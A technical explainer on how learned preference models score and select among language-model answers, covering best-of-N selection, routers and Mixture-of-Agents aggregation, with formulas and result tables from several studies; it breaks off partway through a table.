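# Choosing among AI answers with a learned preference model: what the scores show and when they mislead

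## What happens when a preference model chooses among answers?

A preference model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the preference score, which is higher for answers that people tend to prefer. Researchers often call it a "reward model" because the score can also serve as the reward when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning.

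A language model usually writes a different answer each time it runs on the same prompt, and answers from two different models vary even more. A system can collect several answers to one prompt (the candidates), score each one, and show the user only the highest-scoring one. Some systems instead give a few of the best-scoring candidates to an aggregator, a language model that reads them and writes a final answer.

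### Learning from comparisons

A preference model is trained on comparisons, in which a labeler sees one prompt with two answers and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of 21 language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. The older model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. Developers collect comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

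The judgements are noisy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained their labelers closely, but on a sample of pairs the labelers agreed with them only 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A good share of pairs therefore have no agreed winner for a model to learn.

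A capable language model can replace the human labeler by reading the two answers and picking the better one. This costs far less, and Liu and colleagues report that AI labels can match human labels on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. However, any bias in the AI judge passes into the scores.

To build the preference model itself, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the last layer (which outputs probabilities for the next word) and put in a small layer that outputs one number. They then need a rule that connects two scores with one comparison. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

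$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 point gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 points gives 0.95.

Training adjusts the model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that the labelers actually made. For a single comparison in which answer $w$ won and answer $l$ lost, the loss is

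$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

and training minimises the average of this over all comparisons. In words, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. Suppose the labeler picked A. If the model scored A half a point above B, it gave that choice a probability of 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. If it scored B half a point above A, the probability was 0.38 and the loss is 0.97. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the loss, so training is driven mostly by the pairs that it gets wrong or finds close. Ties need a convention. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, treated a tie as a 50% chance for each answer.

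The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves all the probabilities and losses unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Stiennon and colleagues set zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0. A score of 2.0 is therefore informative only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

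### Scoring one answer or reading two

The model described so far reads one answer at a time. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, calls this pointwise scoring and describes it as the most widely used pattern. Pointwise scoring takes little compute, since N candidates need N runs of the model.

A pairwise preference model reads the prompt and two answers together and outputs which answer is better, or by how much. A model that scores each answer separately can learn from the same comparisons, but in use it reads only one answer at a time. In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argued for the pairwise kind on the ground that answers from good language models often differ only slightly, so even people struggle to grade them without seeing them side by side.

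The drawback of comparing every pair of answers is the amount of computation. The 11 language models that Jiang and colleagues used produce 55 pairs per prompt, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. The order of the answers in a pair can also change the result, so they shuffled the order in training and ran every pair in both orders when ranking. A faster method goes through the candidates once, comparing the current winner with the next candidate, which takes only N − 1 comparisons for N candidates. The full set of comparisons worked best in their experiments.

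A general language model can also be prompted to judge answers. Unlike a preference model, it has not been trained on comparisons specifically for this purpose, and it writes its score as text, such as "85", instead of outputting a number with many decimal places. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of the comparisons between similar candidates ended in a tie. When the top candidates tie, the system has to choose at random. Much of the problem came from the scoring format. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% when the prompt asked GPT-5 which of two answers was better.

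*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared trained preference models with prompted judges on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and neither approach had a clear lead. The best trained preference model in the test, Athene-RM-70B, picked the correct answer in 69% of pairs on average. Claude 3.5 as a prompted judge reached 68% with the judging format of the Arena-Hard benchmark and 59% with that of AlpacaEval. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, but the result shows that the judging format alone can change a judge's accuracy by nine points. The two approaches also now overlap, since some developers train preference models to write a critique before giving a verdict.

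### Best-of-N, top-K and the aggregator

Best-of-N means drawing N candidates and returning the one with the highest preference score. Top-K selection keeps the K highest-scoring candidates, so best-of-N is the case where K is 1. When K is larger, an aggregator has to turn the kept answers into one. In LLM-Blender, for example, the pairwise model ranks the 11 candidates, and a smaller language model writes the final answer from the prompt and the top three.

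Take four candidates for one prompt, with these scores:

| Candidate | Score | Score plus 10 | Predicted chance that A beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 12.0 | – |
| B | 1.5 | 11.5 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.88 |
| D | −1.0 | 9.0 | 0.95 |

Best-of-4 returns A. Top-2 passes only A and B to the aggregator. Adding 10 to every score changes neither these selections nor the probabilities in the last column, because the gaps between the scores stay the same.

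Doubling every score raises A's predicted chance of beating B from 0.62 to 0.73, but best-of-4 still returns A. As Stiennon and colleagues pointed out, best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order preserves the choice. The user therefore sees A with no sign of how close B was. At a predicted probability of 0.62, labelers would prefer B in about 38 of 100 such comparisons, provided that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match people's actual choices.

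Now suppose B is actually the best of the four answers. Best-of-4 discards it, while top-2 passes it to the aggregator. If C is the best, both methods discard it. Keeping three or four candidates would protect against that mistake, but the aggregator would have to read more text, including more weak answers.

### The best candidate as a ceiling

Oracle selection means always choosing the candidate that is truly best. No real system can do this, but researchers use it as an upper limit when they measure real selectors. Landesberg gives an example with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Oracle selection returns the 0.90 answer. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. A better judge can raise the expected quality to at most 0.90, because selection can only return one of the candidates. For the same reason,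 every selector returns a wrong answer when all four candidates are wrong.

Drawing more candidates raises the quality of the best answer available, but doesn't by itself bring the selected answer closer to that quality. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the candidates must also be diverse enough and the selector reliable.

An aggregator does not have this ceiling, because it writes new text. It can take a correct first step from one candidate and a correct second step from another. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a system in which several language models propose answers and an aggregator combines them, sometimes over several layers. They prompted the aggregator to write a refined reply and warned it that some of the answers may be biased or incorrect. For comparison, they had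 the same aggregator model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, pick one of the proposed answers instead. Writing a new answer did significantly better than picking one on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions.

That result doesn't show where the improvement comes from. An aggregator that gets a problem right may have combined the candidates, copied a correct one, or ignored them all and solved the problem from scratch. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities using a small model, Qwen3-4B. In one artificial task, the right answer was the sum of two values, and two wrong candidates each supplied a different one. The aggregator was right 76.7% of the time. Without the candidates, the same model was never right, and any selector would have failed too, so a model can combine wrong answers into a right one.

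The aggregator did less well on competition mathematics. When all four candidates were wrong, it still reached the right answer 15.5% of the time, but the same model got 27.7% when it solved the problem afresh, so seeing the wrong candidates made it worse. When exactly one of the four was correct, the aggregator scored 67.2%, where oracle selection would have scored 100%. An aggregator can thus do worse than the best candidate as well as better. These results come from 60 problems and one small model with no training in aggregation. Such training may help. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes an aggregator that learns both to adopt a correct candidate when there is one and to construct a new solution when there isn't.

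### From summaries to agents

The practice grew out of OpenAI's work on training language models with human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues used their preference model mainly as the reward in reinforcement learning. They tried best-of-N in a side experiment, as a simple way to see what happens when one selects strongly on a measure of quality. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post and compared selection by their preference models with selection by ROUGE, an older measure that counts overlapping words. Selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower level of quality.

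A year later, Nakano and colleagues used selection as their main method. They trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser, and trained a preference model on about 16,000 comparisons. Their largest system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the highest-scoring one. Labelers preferred its answers to those of the same model without selection 68% of the time, and to those of the people who had demonstrated the task 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same preference model did less well: labelers preferred the resulting answers 58% of the time to those of the model with neither selection nor reinforcement learning. The researchers suggested that 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites and then judge what it had found with hindsight.

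Best-of-N is now widely used, often with a prompted judge selecting the answer. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that with judges such as GPT-OSS-20B, the selected answer beat a single answer by an average of 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 points with 40. Each extra candidate adds less as N grows but takes as much compute to generate as the last. A higher score also doesn't guarantee a better answer, because choosing from very many candidates with a flawed preference model can lower the true quality of the selected answer (over-optimisation).

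Selection can also apply to the individual steps of a task. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) applies the method to agents that work in many steps. At each turn, one language model proposes several next actions and another chooses among them. Preference models are also still used in training, their original role. The training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes its reward from an openly available preference model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and collects no new human labels. For mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer, developers can use the checker instead of a preference model, but a checker can't grade tone or helpfulness. Other systems draw candidates from several language models, and there the scores can help determine which models' answers reach the aggregator.

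## How do preference scores decide which models feed an aggregator?

One language model in a pool is rarely the best at everything. Jiang and colleagues collected answers to the same prompts from 11 open models from 2023 and had ChatGPT rank them. Vicuna ranked first most often, but on only 21% of prompts. Koala's average rank was just 6.76, but its answers were at least as good as Vicuna's on 40% of prompts. A system that always used the strongest model would therefore miss many of the best answers.

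The original Mixture-of-Agents passes every answer to the aggregator, which takes a lot of compute and includes weak answers. A system can use preference scores to be more selective. It can run every model and keep only the highest-scoring answers, or it can learn from past scores which models suit which prompts and run only those. If the models work in several layers, it can choose again before each layer.

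### After every model has answered

LLM-Blender's pairwise ranker, a model with about 400 million parameters, scores two answers at a time. The difference between their scores is the ranker's confidence that the first answer is better. Scoring all 55 pairs in both orders takes 110 comparisons. The results fill a matrix $M$, in which $M_{ij}$ is the confidence that answer $i$ beats answer $j$.

Here is an invented matrix for three answers. Each row shows how one answer fared against the others:

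| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | −0.2 | – | 2.0 |
| C | −0.5 | −1.6 | – |

If the reading order made no difference, the entry for A against B would be the exact opposite of the entry for B against A. To combine the two orders, LLM-Blender uses a rule called MaxLogits, which adds up an answer's row and subtracts its column:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \neq i} (M_{ij} - M_{ji})$$

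A's row adds up to 0.7 and its column to −0.7, so A scores 1.4. B scores 3.0 and C scores −4.4. MaxLogits therefore chooses B, whose large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. The alternative rule, MaxWins, counts only victories. A wins all four of its comparisons and B wins two, so MaxWins would choose A. Jiang and colleagues got their best results with MaxLogits, but under this rule a ranker that is overconfident about some pairs can change the winner even when it gets the direction of every comparison right.

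The three highest-ranked answers then go to the aggregator, a version of Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters. The researchers measured success by the average rank that ChatGPT gave each method, where 1 is the best:

| Method | Average rank | Share of prompts in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the 11 answers | 6.14 | 29% |
| Best single model (Open Assistant) | 3.90 | 52% |
| Answer selected by the ranker | 3.20 | 65% |
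| Answer fused from the top three | 3.01 | 69% |

How much the ranker contributes depends on the measure. By average rank, selection accounts for most of the improvement and fusion adds a little more. In direct comparisons, the selected answers were at least as good as Vicuna's on 55% of prompts, compared with 63% for Open Assistant alone and 71% for the fused answers.

The ranker learned from BARTScore, an automatic measure of how closely a text matches a reference answer, rather than from human preferences. In each training pair, the answer with the higher BARTScore counted as the better one. ChatGPT or GPT-4 had written about 93% of the reference answers in the dataset, so the ranker learned to favour answers that resemble those of OpenAI's models. ChatGPT, one of those models, then graded the results, because the researchers could not afford a large human evaluation. People might well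 agree with ChatGPT's rankings, but the researchers didn't check whether they do.

The ranker outperformed BARTScore, the measure it learned from. Its choices had an average rank of 3.20, compared with 3.69 when the researchers always chose the answer with the highest BARTScore, even though the ranker never saw the reference answer. This is probably because BARTScore penalises good answers that use different words from the reference. Over 100,000 training prompts, many such errors cancel out, and the ranker learns the more general pattern.

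The main drawback is cost. All 11 models have to write an answer before the system can discard eight of them.

### Before any model answers

*Routing to the Expert* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) moves this work from use to training. It introduces ZOOTER, a router that reads only the prompt and picks one of six experts. All six are 13-billion-parameter models from the Llama family, including one specialised in code and one in mathematics. The chosen expert's answer goes straight to the user, without an aggregator. But a mixture can use the same kind of router to choose several experts, so ZOOTER's training method is relevant here.

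To train the router, the researchers had all six experts answer 47,986 prompts. A preference model called QwenRM scored every answer. The softmax function then turned the six scores for each prompt, $r_1$ to $r_6$, into target probabilities that add up to 1:

$$t_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

The router, a small model with 86 million parameters, outputs its own probability $z_i$ for each expert. Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

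$$\text{loss} = \sum_i z_i \log \frac{z_i}{t_i}$$

The loss is zero when the router's probabilities match the targets and grows as they differ more. Nobody has to write correct answers to the prompts, because the preference scores supply the whole training signal.

Because the scores decide which models feed the aggregator, errors in them are a problem. When the preference model QwenRM gave similar scores to all six answers to a prompt, the answer it chose tended to get a low grade from GPT-4 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations. Lu and colleagues took this as a sign that QwenRM was uncertain on those prompts. Another possibility is that the prompts were hard and all six answers were poor.

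Their remedy was to average over similar prompts. A separate model labelled each prompt with tags for its subject and type of task. For each tag, the researchers calculated every expert's average score, and then mixed that average with the score on the individual prompt:

$$r_i^* = \beta \, r_i + (1 - \beta) \, \bar{r}_i$$

Here $\bar{r}_i$ is the expert's average for the tag, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the individual score. Suppose a pool has three experts and the prompt is a programming question. The preference model gives the general model's answer the highest score, although the code model usually does better on such questions:

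| | General model | Code model | Maths model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on this prompt | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Average score for the tag | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Mixed score with β = 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 0.0 |
| Target from the prompt's score alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Target from the mixed score | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Without averaging, training on this prompt would lead the router to send programming questions to the general model. Averaging gives the code model the highest target instead. A router that gave each expert a probability of one third would have a loss of 0.14 on the mixed targets, and training would shift its probabilities towards the code model.

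Tag averages helped the router more than individual scores did. Lu and colleagues ranked each method on 26 test sets and averaged the ranks, so lower is better. The router had an average rank of 2.34 when trained on individual scores alone, 2.06 with tag averages alone, and 1.97 with the best mixture of the two (β = 0.3). It seems to have learned mainly which experts are good at which topics, and much less about individual prompts.

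Unlike best-of-N, the softmax also depends on how far apart the scores are. In the example, doubling every score would raise the general model's unaveraged target from 0.67 to 0.87. A preference model that exaggerates the gaps between answers therefore trains an overconfident router, even if it ranks every answer correctly.

In the main comparison, ZOOTER came first on 44% of the test sets. Llama-2-Chat, which the researchers treated as the best single model, came first on 31%. ZOOTER's average rank was also better, at 1.94 against 2.23. But another model in the pool, WizardLM, had an average rank of 1.83, so the router did not clearly beat every model in its pool. Its advantage over selecting among finished answers is that it runs one large model per prompt instead of six.

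The researchers also tested a method that takes more compute, in which all six experts answer and a ranker picks the best answer. They compared five rankers, including the one from LLM-Blender. GPT-4 graded the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The last column is the average accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming), which score each answer as right or wrong.

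| Method | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model in each column | 0.91 | 7.15 | 44.2 |
| OAssistRM | 0.79 | 6.59 | 35.1 |
| LLM-Blender's ranker | 0.83 | 6.21 | 36.4 |
| Auto-J | 0.89 | 7.03 | 32.2 |
| QwenRM | 0.92 | 7.26 | 38.6 |
| UltraRM | 0.92 | 7.18 | 40.1 |
| ZOOTER (router) | 0.93 | 7.11 | 34.2 |
| Oracle selection | 0.98 | 8.25 | 75.3 |

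On the chat benchmarks, selecting answers with QwenRM or UltraRM slightly beat the best single model. On the questions with right and wrong answers, every ranker did worse than using WizardLM each time. UltraRM came closest, scoring 40.1 against WizardLM's 44.2. The six experts averaged 34.5 on these questions, which is the expected score for choosing among them at random. Auto-J scored below that average, and ZOOTER scored about the same as it. Lu and colleagues concluded that preference models still struggled to judge knowledge, mathematics and code. All five rankers date from 2023, so the exact figures describe that generation.

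The oracle's 75.3 shows that at least one expert was often right when the ranker chose a wrong answer. But it overstates what a better ranker could achieve, because it includes lucky guesses. MMLU questions have four options, so if six models guessed at random, at least one would be right 82% of the time. A real ranker has little in the text to distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

### Between layers

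In a layered Mixture-of-Agents, each model takes the previous layer's answers as input and writes a new one. The total input grows quickly as models are added, because each new model must process the existing answers and also produces another answer for the next layer to process. *SMoA* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sparse Mixture-of-Agents to reduce this input. After each layer, a judge picks the best $k$ answers, and only those go forward. The judge is a prompted language model that gives its choices as text, so this design uses no numerical preference score.

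In one example, the task is to find the chance of drawing two n's from a set of 11 letters, four of which are n. Two of the four models gave the correct answer, 6/55, though one left it as a product of fractions. The other two answered 1/15 and 16/21. The judge kept both correct answers and dropped both wrong ones. A second prompted model, the moderator, then determined that the process could stop early.

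The number of answers to keep made a clear difference. With Qwen2-72B on MMAU, a benchmark of mathematics, tool use and programming, the system scored as follows:

| Answers kept, out of four | MMAU score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.86 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 24.57 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 27.85 | 1.92 |
| 4 (no selection) | 26.37 | 2.11 |

Dropping one answer and keeping three improved the results, but dropping two made them worse than dropping none. Keeping three also gave the best results on the two other benchmarks, by small margins. This pattern fits a judge that can identify the worst answer but often discards a useful one when it has to drop a second. The results come from one model and four settings, and the researchers gave no margins of error, so the best number to keep could easily be different for another pool.

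The judge also contributed less to the savings than the moderator did. The full mixture cost 3.25 on the same scale, and the sparse mixture, which kept two answers, cost 1.75. Removing the judge's selection raised the sparse mixture's cost only to 2.11, but removing the moderator's early stopping raised it to 3.70, more than the full mixture. A judge can reduce what the next layer reads, but it chooses only after every model in the current layer has run.

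Archon, a framework that searches for good combinations of such components, includes a similar prompted ranker that keeps the top K answers. Saad-Falcon, Lafuente and colleagues (2024) found in *An Architecture Search Framework for Inference-Time Techniques* that on two chat benchmarks, this ranker did 10.8% better than random choice and came within 2.7% of oracle selection.

### Routing inside a mixture

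*RouteMoA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a router with a layered mixture. The router scores the models from the prompt alone and chooses a few for the first layer, without running the others. Before each later layer, it revises its scores using the answers so far and chooses again. After the last layer, a single model aggregates the answers.

The router's training targets address the weakness that ZOOTER's results exposed. ZOOTER learned from preference scores alone, and did no better than chance on questions with right and wrong answers. In RouteMoA, each model's target on a training prompt combines correctness with a preference score:

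$$\text{target} = \lambda \, c + (1 - \lambda) \, r$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $r$ is the score from a small preference model, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which weights correctness and preference equally. A correct but clumsy answer with a preference score of 0.3 gets a target of 0.65. A polished but wrong answer with a score of 0.9 gets 0.45.

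Correctness affects the ranking more than preference does, even though the two have equal weight. If preference scores run from 0 to 1, a correct answer gets a combined score of at least 0.5 and a wrong one gets at most 0.5, so correctness decides every comparison between a right and a wrong answer. The preference score only orders the answers within each group.

The router turns the prompt into a list of 768 numbers and stores a list of the same length for each model. To score a model, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and applies the sigmoid function to the sum. During training, the targets determine which few models count as best and which few as worst on each prompt. One loss pulls the prompt's list towards those of the best models and away from those of the worst, and a second pulls the lists of similar prompts together. Unlike ZOOTER's softmax, this method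 uses only the order of the targets, so an exaggerated gap between two models does no harm as long as their order is right.

The later corrections come from the models' own ratings. Each active model rates its answer from 0 to 1 while writing it. From the third layer on, the router also uses the ratings that the previous layer's top-scoring model gave to the answers it had read. These ratings need no separate model calls. The router puts the different scores on a common scale and averages them.

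In one example, the prompt was a reading-comprehension question about weightlifting. The router gave Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model, a score of 0.74 and chose it for the first layer along with Ministral and Bio-Medical-Llama. Qwen2.5-Math and Bio-Medical-Llama then rated their own answers at only 0.4, which lowered their scores to 0.66 and 0.65. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5-Coder, which are stronger at reading comprehension, replaced them in the second layer. Bio-Medical-Llama's answer was correct, so a low self-rating doesn't reliably indicate a mistake.

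Wang and colleagues tested the system on a pool of 15 models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, the smallest of which has 4 billion parameters:

| System | Accuracy | Cost compared with the full mixture | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteMoA | 78.6% | 10% | 90 seconds |
| Full Mixture-of-Agents | 71.3% | 100% | 248 seconds |
| Sparse Mixture-of-Agents | 69.7% | 22% | 195 seconds |

RouteMoA cost 89.8% less than the full mixture because most of the models never run. The accuracy gain is harder to interpret. It comes almost entirely from mathematics, where RouteMoA scored 73.3% and the full mixture 49.7%, and from text generation, where they scored 51.9% and 41.9%. In the other three categories they were within 2.3 points of each other. The whole test had only 450 questions, 15 from each of 30 datasets.

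The comparison may also be unfair to the older designs. In an appendix, the researchers call both infeasible with a pool this large, because running every model costs too much and the combined answers exceed the length a model can read. They don't explain how they obtained the two baseline scores anyway. If the baselines used shortened answers or a poorly chosen subset of models, that accounts for part of the gap.

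A second experiment used a pool of five smaller models, which all the designs can handle. RouteMoA averaged 83.1%, the sparse mixture 82.6% and the full mixture 80.9%. Oracle routing, which sends each question to a model that answers it correctly whenever there is one, reached 92.5%. The results for each benchmark show where RouteMoA fell short:

| Benchmark | Best single model | RouteMoA | Oracle routing |
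|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 80.7 (Qwen2.5-Math) | 76.0 | 83.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 90.2 (Gemma-2) | 88.2 | 96.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 79.8 (Qwen2.5-Coder) | 79.8 | 86.7 |
| RACE-high (reading comprehension) | 85.6 (Gemma-2) | 81.0 | 94.5 |
| MMLU, biomedical subjects | 87.0 (Bio-Medical-Llama) | 79.3 | 95.6 |

The published averages are not simple means of these columns. The simple means are 80.9 for RouteMoA and 91.5 for oracle routing, a similar gap.

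On each benchmark, at least one model working alone did as well as RouteMoA or better. A system that recognised the type of question and always called the matching specialist would average 84.7%, compared with 80.9% for RouteMoA by the same calculation. Like ZOOTER's tag averages, this suggests that much of the benefit of routing comes from knowing which model is good at which topic. However, topics are easier to recognise in benchmarks than in real prompts, which often mix several.

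When at least one model could answer a question, the router's three highest-scored models included a capable one 97.9% of the time, and its first choice was capable 90.7% of the time. If those rates hold for the questions behind the 92.5% figure, the initial shortlist included a capable model for about 91% of all questions, but the finished system answered only 83% correctly. Most of the loss would then occur after the first selection, when the models read each other's answers and the aggregator writes the final one. Under the same assumption, sending each question to the router's first choice alone would score about 84%, roughly the same as the whole mixture.

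### How much of this is due to the preference score?

We can't answer this from RouteMoA's results, because the system differs from the full mixture in several ways at once. The router learns from correct answers as well as preference scores, the models rate themselves and each other, and the aggregator receives fewer answers. Wang and colleagues removed each kind of rating in turn in the five-model pool. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.6% without the self-ratings and to 82.7% without the ratings of other models, so neither kind contributes much alone.

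They also varied $\lambda$, the weight on correctness, from 0.1 to 0.9, but never set it to 0 or 1, which would have trained the router only on preference scores or only on correctness. If the preference scores lie between 0 and 1, every $\lambda$ from 0.5 upwards puts the models in the same order. The loss depends only on that order, so the small differences between those settings would be mostly chance.

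The lowest setting, $\lambda$ = 0.1, is more informative because the preference score makes up 90% of the target and a wrong answer can easily outrank a correct one. The router's first choice was still a capable model 85.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% at the equal mix. Preference scores thus seem to contain much of the information about which model will answer correctly, but adding correctness helps. The scores could also partly reflect a bias towards the style of particular models.

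To isolate the effect of the preference score, researchers would need to train one router on correctness alone, one on preference scores alone and one on a mixture of the two, and run them with the same number of models and the same aggregator. They would also need a baseline that picks models at random, because an aggregator may do better simply by receiving fewer answers.

The choice of preference model can also vary. *CTTS* (2025) introduces Collective Test-Time Scaling, which uses one search to find the best combination of language models and another to find the best combination of preference models to score their answers.

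Deployed products don't necessarily score answers. According to Nous Research's *Mixture of Agents*, the company's Hermes agent passes the models' answers straight to the aggregator. OpenRouter's *Fusion Router* describes an analyst model that compares the answers and reports where they agree, contradict each other or leave gaps.

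## Does the aggregator do better when it sees only the top-scored answers?

The best answers to show a user may not be the best set to give an aggregator. A preference score measures how good an answer is on its own, not what it adds to the others. Three excellent answers may all contain the same information, while a mediocre one may contain a fact that they lack.

The evidence so far suggests that removing clearly weak answers often helps an aggregator, because the quality of its inputs matters more than their variety. Keeping only the top-scored answers is riskier, because they may share a mistake that the preference model misses. Few experiments test this directly, and most of those filter answers with a prompted judge instead of a trained preference model.

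### Useful answers from weak models

Wang and colleagues based the original Mixture-of-Agents on a finding about six open models from 2024. A model wrote better answers after reading other models' answers to the same prompt, even when those answers were worse than what it could write alone. They measured this on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's own. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for answer length.

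They also tested how useful each model's answers were to an aggregator. Each model in turn wrote six answers to every prompt, and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat combined them. The scores for each model alone come from Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, who later used the same six models:

| Model | Score alone | Aggregator's score after reading six of its answers |
|---|---|---|
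| WizardLM-2-8x22B | 53.1 | 63.8 |
| Qwen1.5-110B-Chat | 43.9 | 56.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 36.6 | 53.3 |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 60.6 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 30.2 | 54.8 |
| dbrx-instruct | 25.4 | 55.1 |

The aggregator scored 43.9 alone, so even the weakest model's answers helped it. Much of that gain comes from reading several answers, since reading six of its own raised the aggregator's score to 56.7. LLaMA-3's answers raised it further, although LLaMA-3 alone scored almost ten points lower than the aggregator. A filter that ranked these models perfectly by individual quality would put LLaMA-3 fourth, even though its answers were the second most useful.

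The aggregator also did better when it wrote a new answer than when it picked one of the candidates. Its answers overlapped more with the candidates that the GPT-4 judge preferred, so it seems to do some filtering of its own.

*Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) constructs an extreme case in which an aggregator has its own guess at a yes-or-no question and can read the answers of two of four contributors. Two contributors are each right 80% of the time. The other two are no better than chance and almost always agree with each other, but the aggregator's guess is right whenever they agree and wrong whenever they disagree. By reading these two, the aggregator can answer every question correctly, while with any other pair it is right at most 90% of the time. Choosing contributors by accuracy picks the wrong pair, and so does choosing those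 that disagree most often.

The example is artificial, but the researchers saw a milder version on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The contributor that helped an aggregator most was sometimes weak on its own. To address this, they build the set of contributors gradually, using a few hundred questions with known answers to estimate what each one adds. Testing every possible set would be impractical because there are 15,504 ways to choose 5 contributors from 20.

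### Repeating the strongest model

Li and colleagues questioned whether mixing different models helps. Their method, Self-MoA, gives the aggregator several answers from the strongest model. With six answers from WizardLM, Self-MoA scored 65.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 59.1 when the same aggregator received one answer from each of six models.

The original results already favoured repeating WizardLM over mixing models. As the table shows, six answers from WizardLM scored 63.8, while the six-model mix scored 61.3 in the same setting. Wang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that different models work better than repeated answers from one, because they compared the mix with repeated answers from Qwen1.5-110B-Chat. WizardLM's advantage over the mix was 2.5 points in the original experiment and 6.6 in the later one.

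A second experiment used three specialised models: Qwen2-7B-Instruct for general knowledge (MMLU), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for predicting the inputs and outputs of short programs (CRUX), and Qwen2-Math-7B for competition mathematics (MATH). Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the aggregator and read six answers per question. Li and colleagues tried 13 mixes of the three models:

| What the system used | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
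|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the best model for the task | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| The best of the 13 mixes for the task | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six answers from the best model for the task | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |

Repeating the best model beat all 13 mixes on every benchmark, though by only 0.1 points on MMLU. On CRUX and MATH, every mix did worse than a single answer from the specialist. On MATH, even aggregating six answers from the specialist did worse than using one, probably because the aggregator was weaker at mathematics than the specialist. When the specialist aggregated its own answers, accuracy rose to 69.8.

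This comparison assumes that the best model for each task is known. If it isn't, the obvious choice is to repeat the coding model, which had the highest average across the three benchmarks. Doing so gave an average of 59.7. Two of the 13 mixes did slightly better, at 59.9 and 60.0, while choosing the right specialist for each task gave 62.7. Knowing the topic therefore added about three points, far more than mixing did, and a router can often identify the topic.

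### The trade-off between quality and diversity

To find out what makes a good set of answers, Li and colleagues ran more than 200 experiments, varying the mix of models and the temperature, a setting that makes answers more or less random. They measured quality as the average accuracy of the six contributors, and diversity with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set contains. The score ranges from 1 for six identical answers to 6 for six answers with nothing in common.

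They then fitted a straight-line relationship for each benchmark:

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha q + \beta d + \gamma$$

Here $q$ is quality and $d$ is diversity, both measured in standard deviations from their average, and $\gamma$ is a constant. Both contributed, but quality mattered more:

| Benchmark | Effect of quality (α) | Effect of diversity (β) | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
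| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 | 77% |
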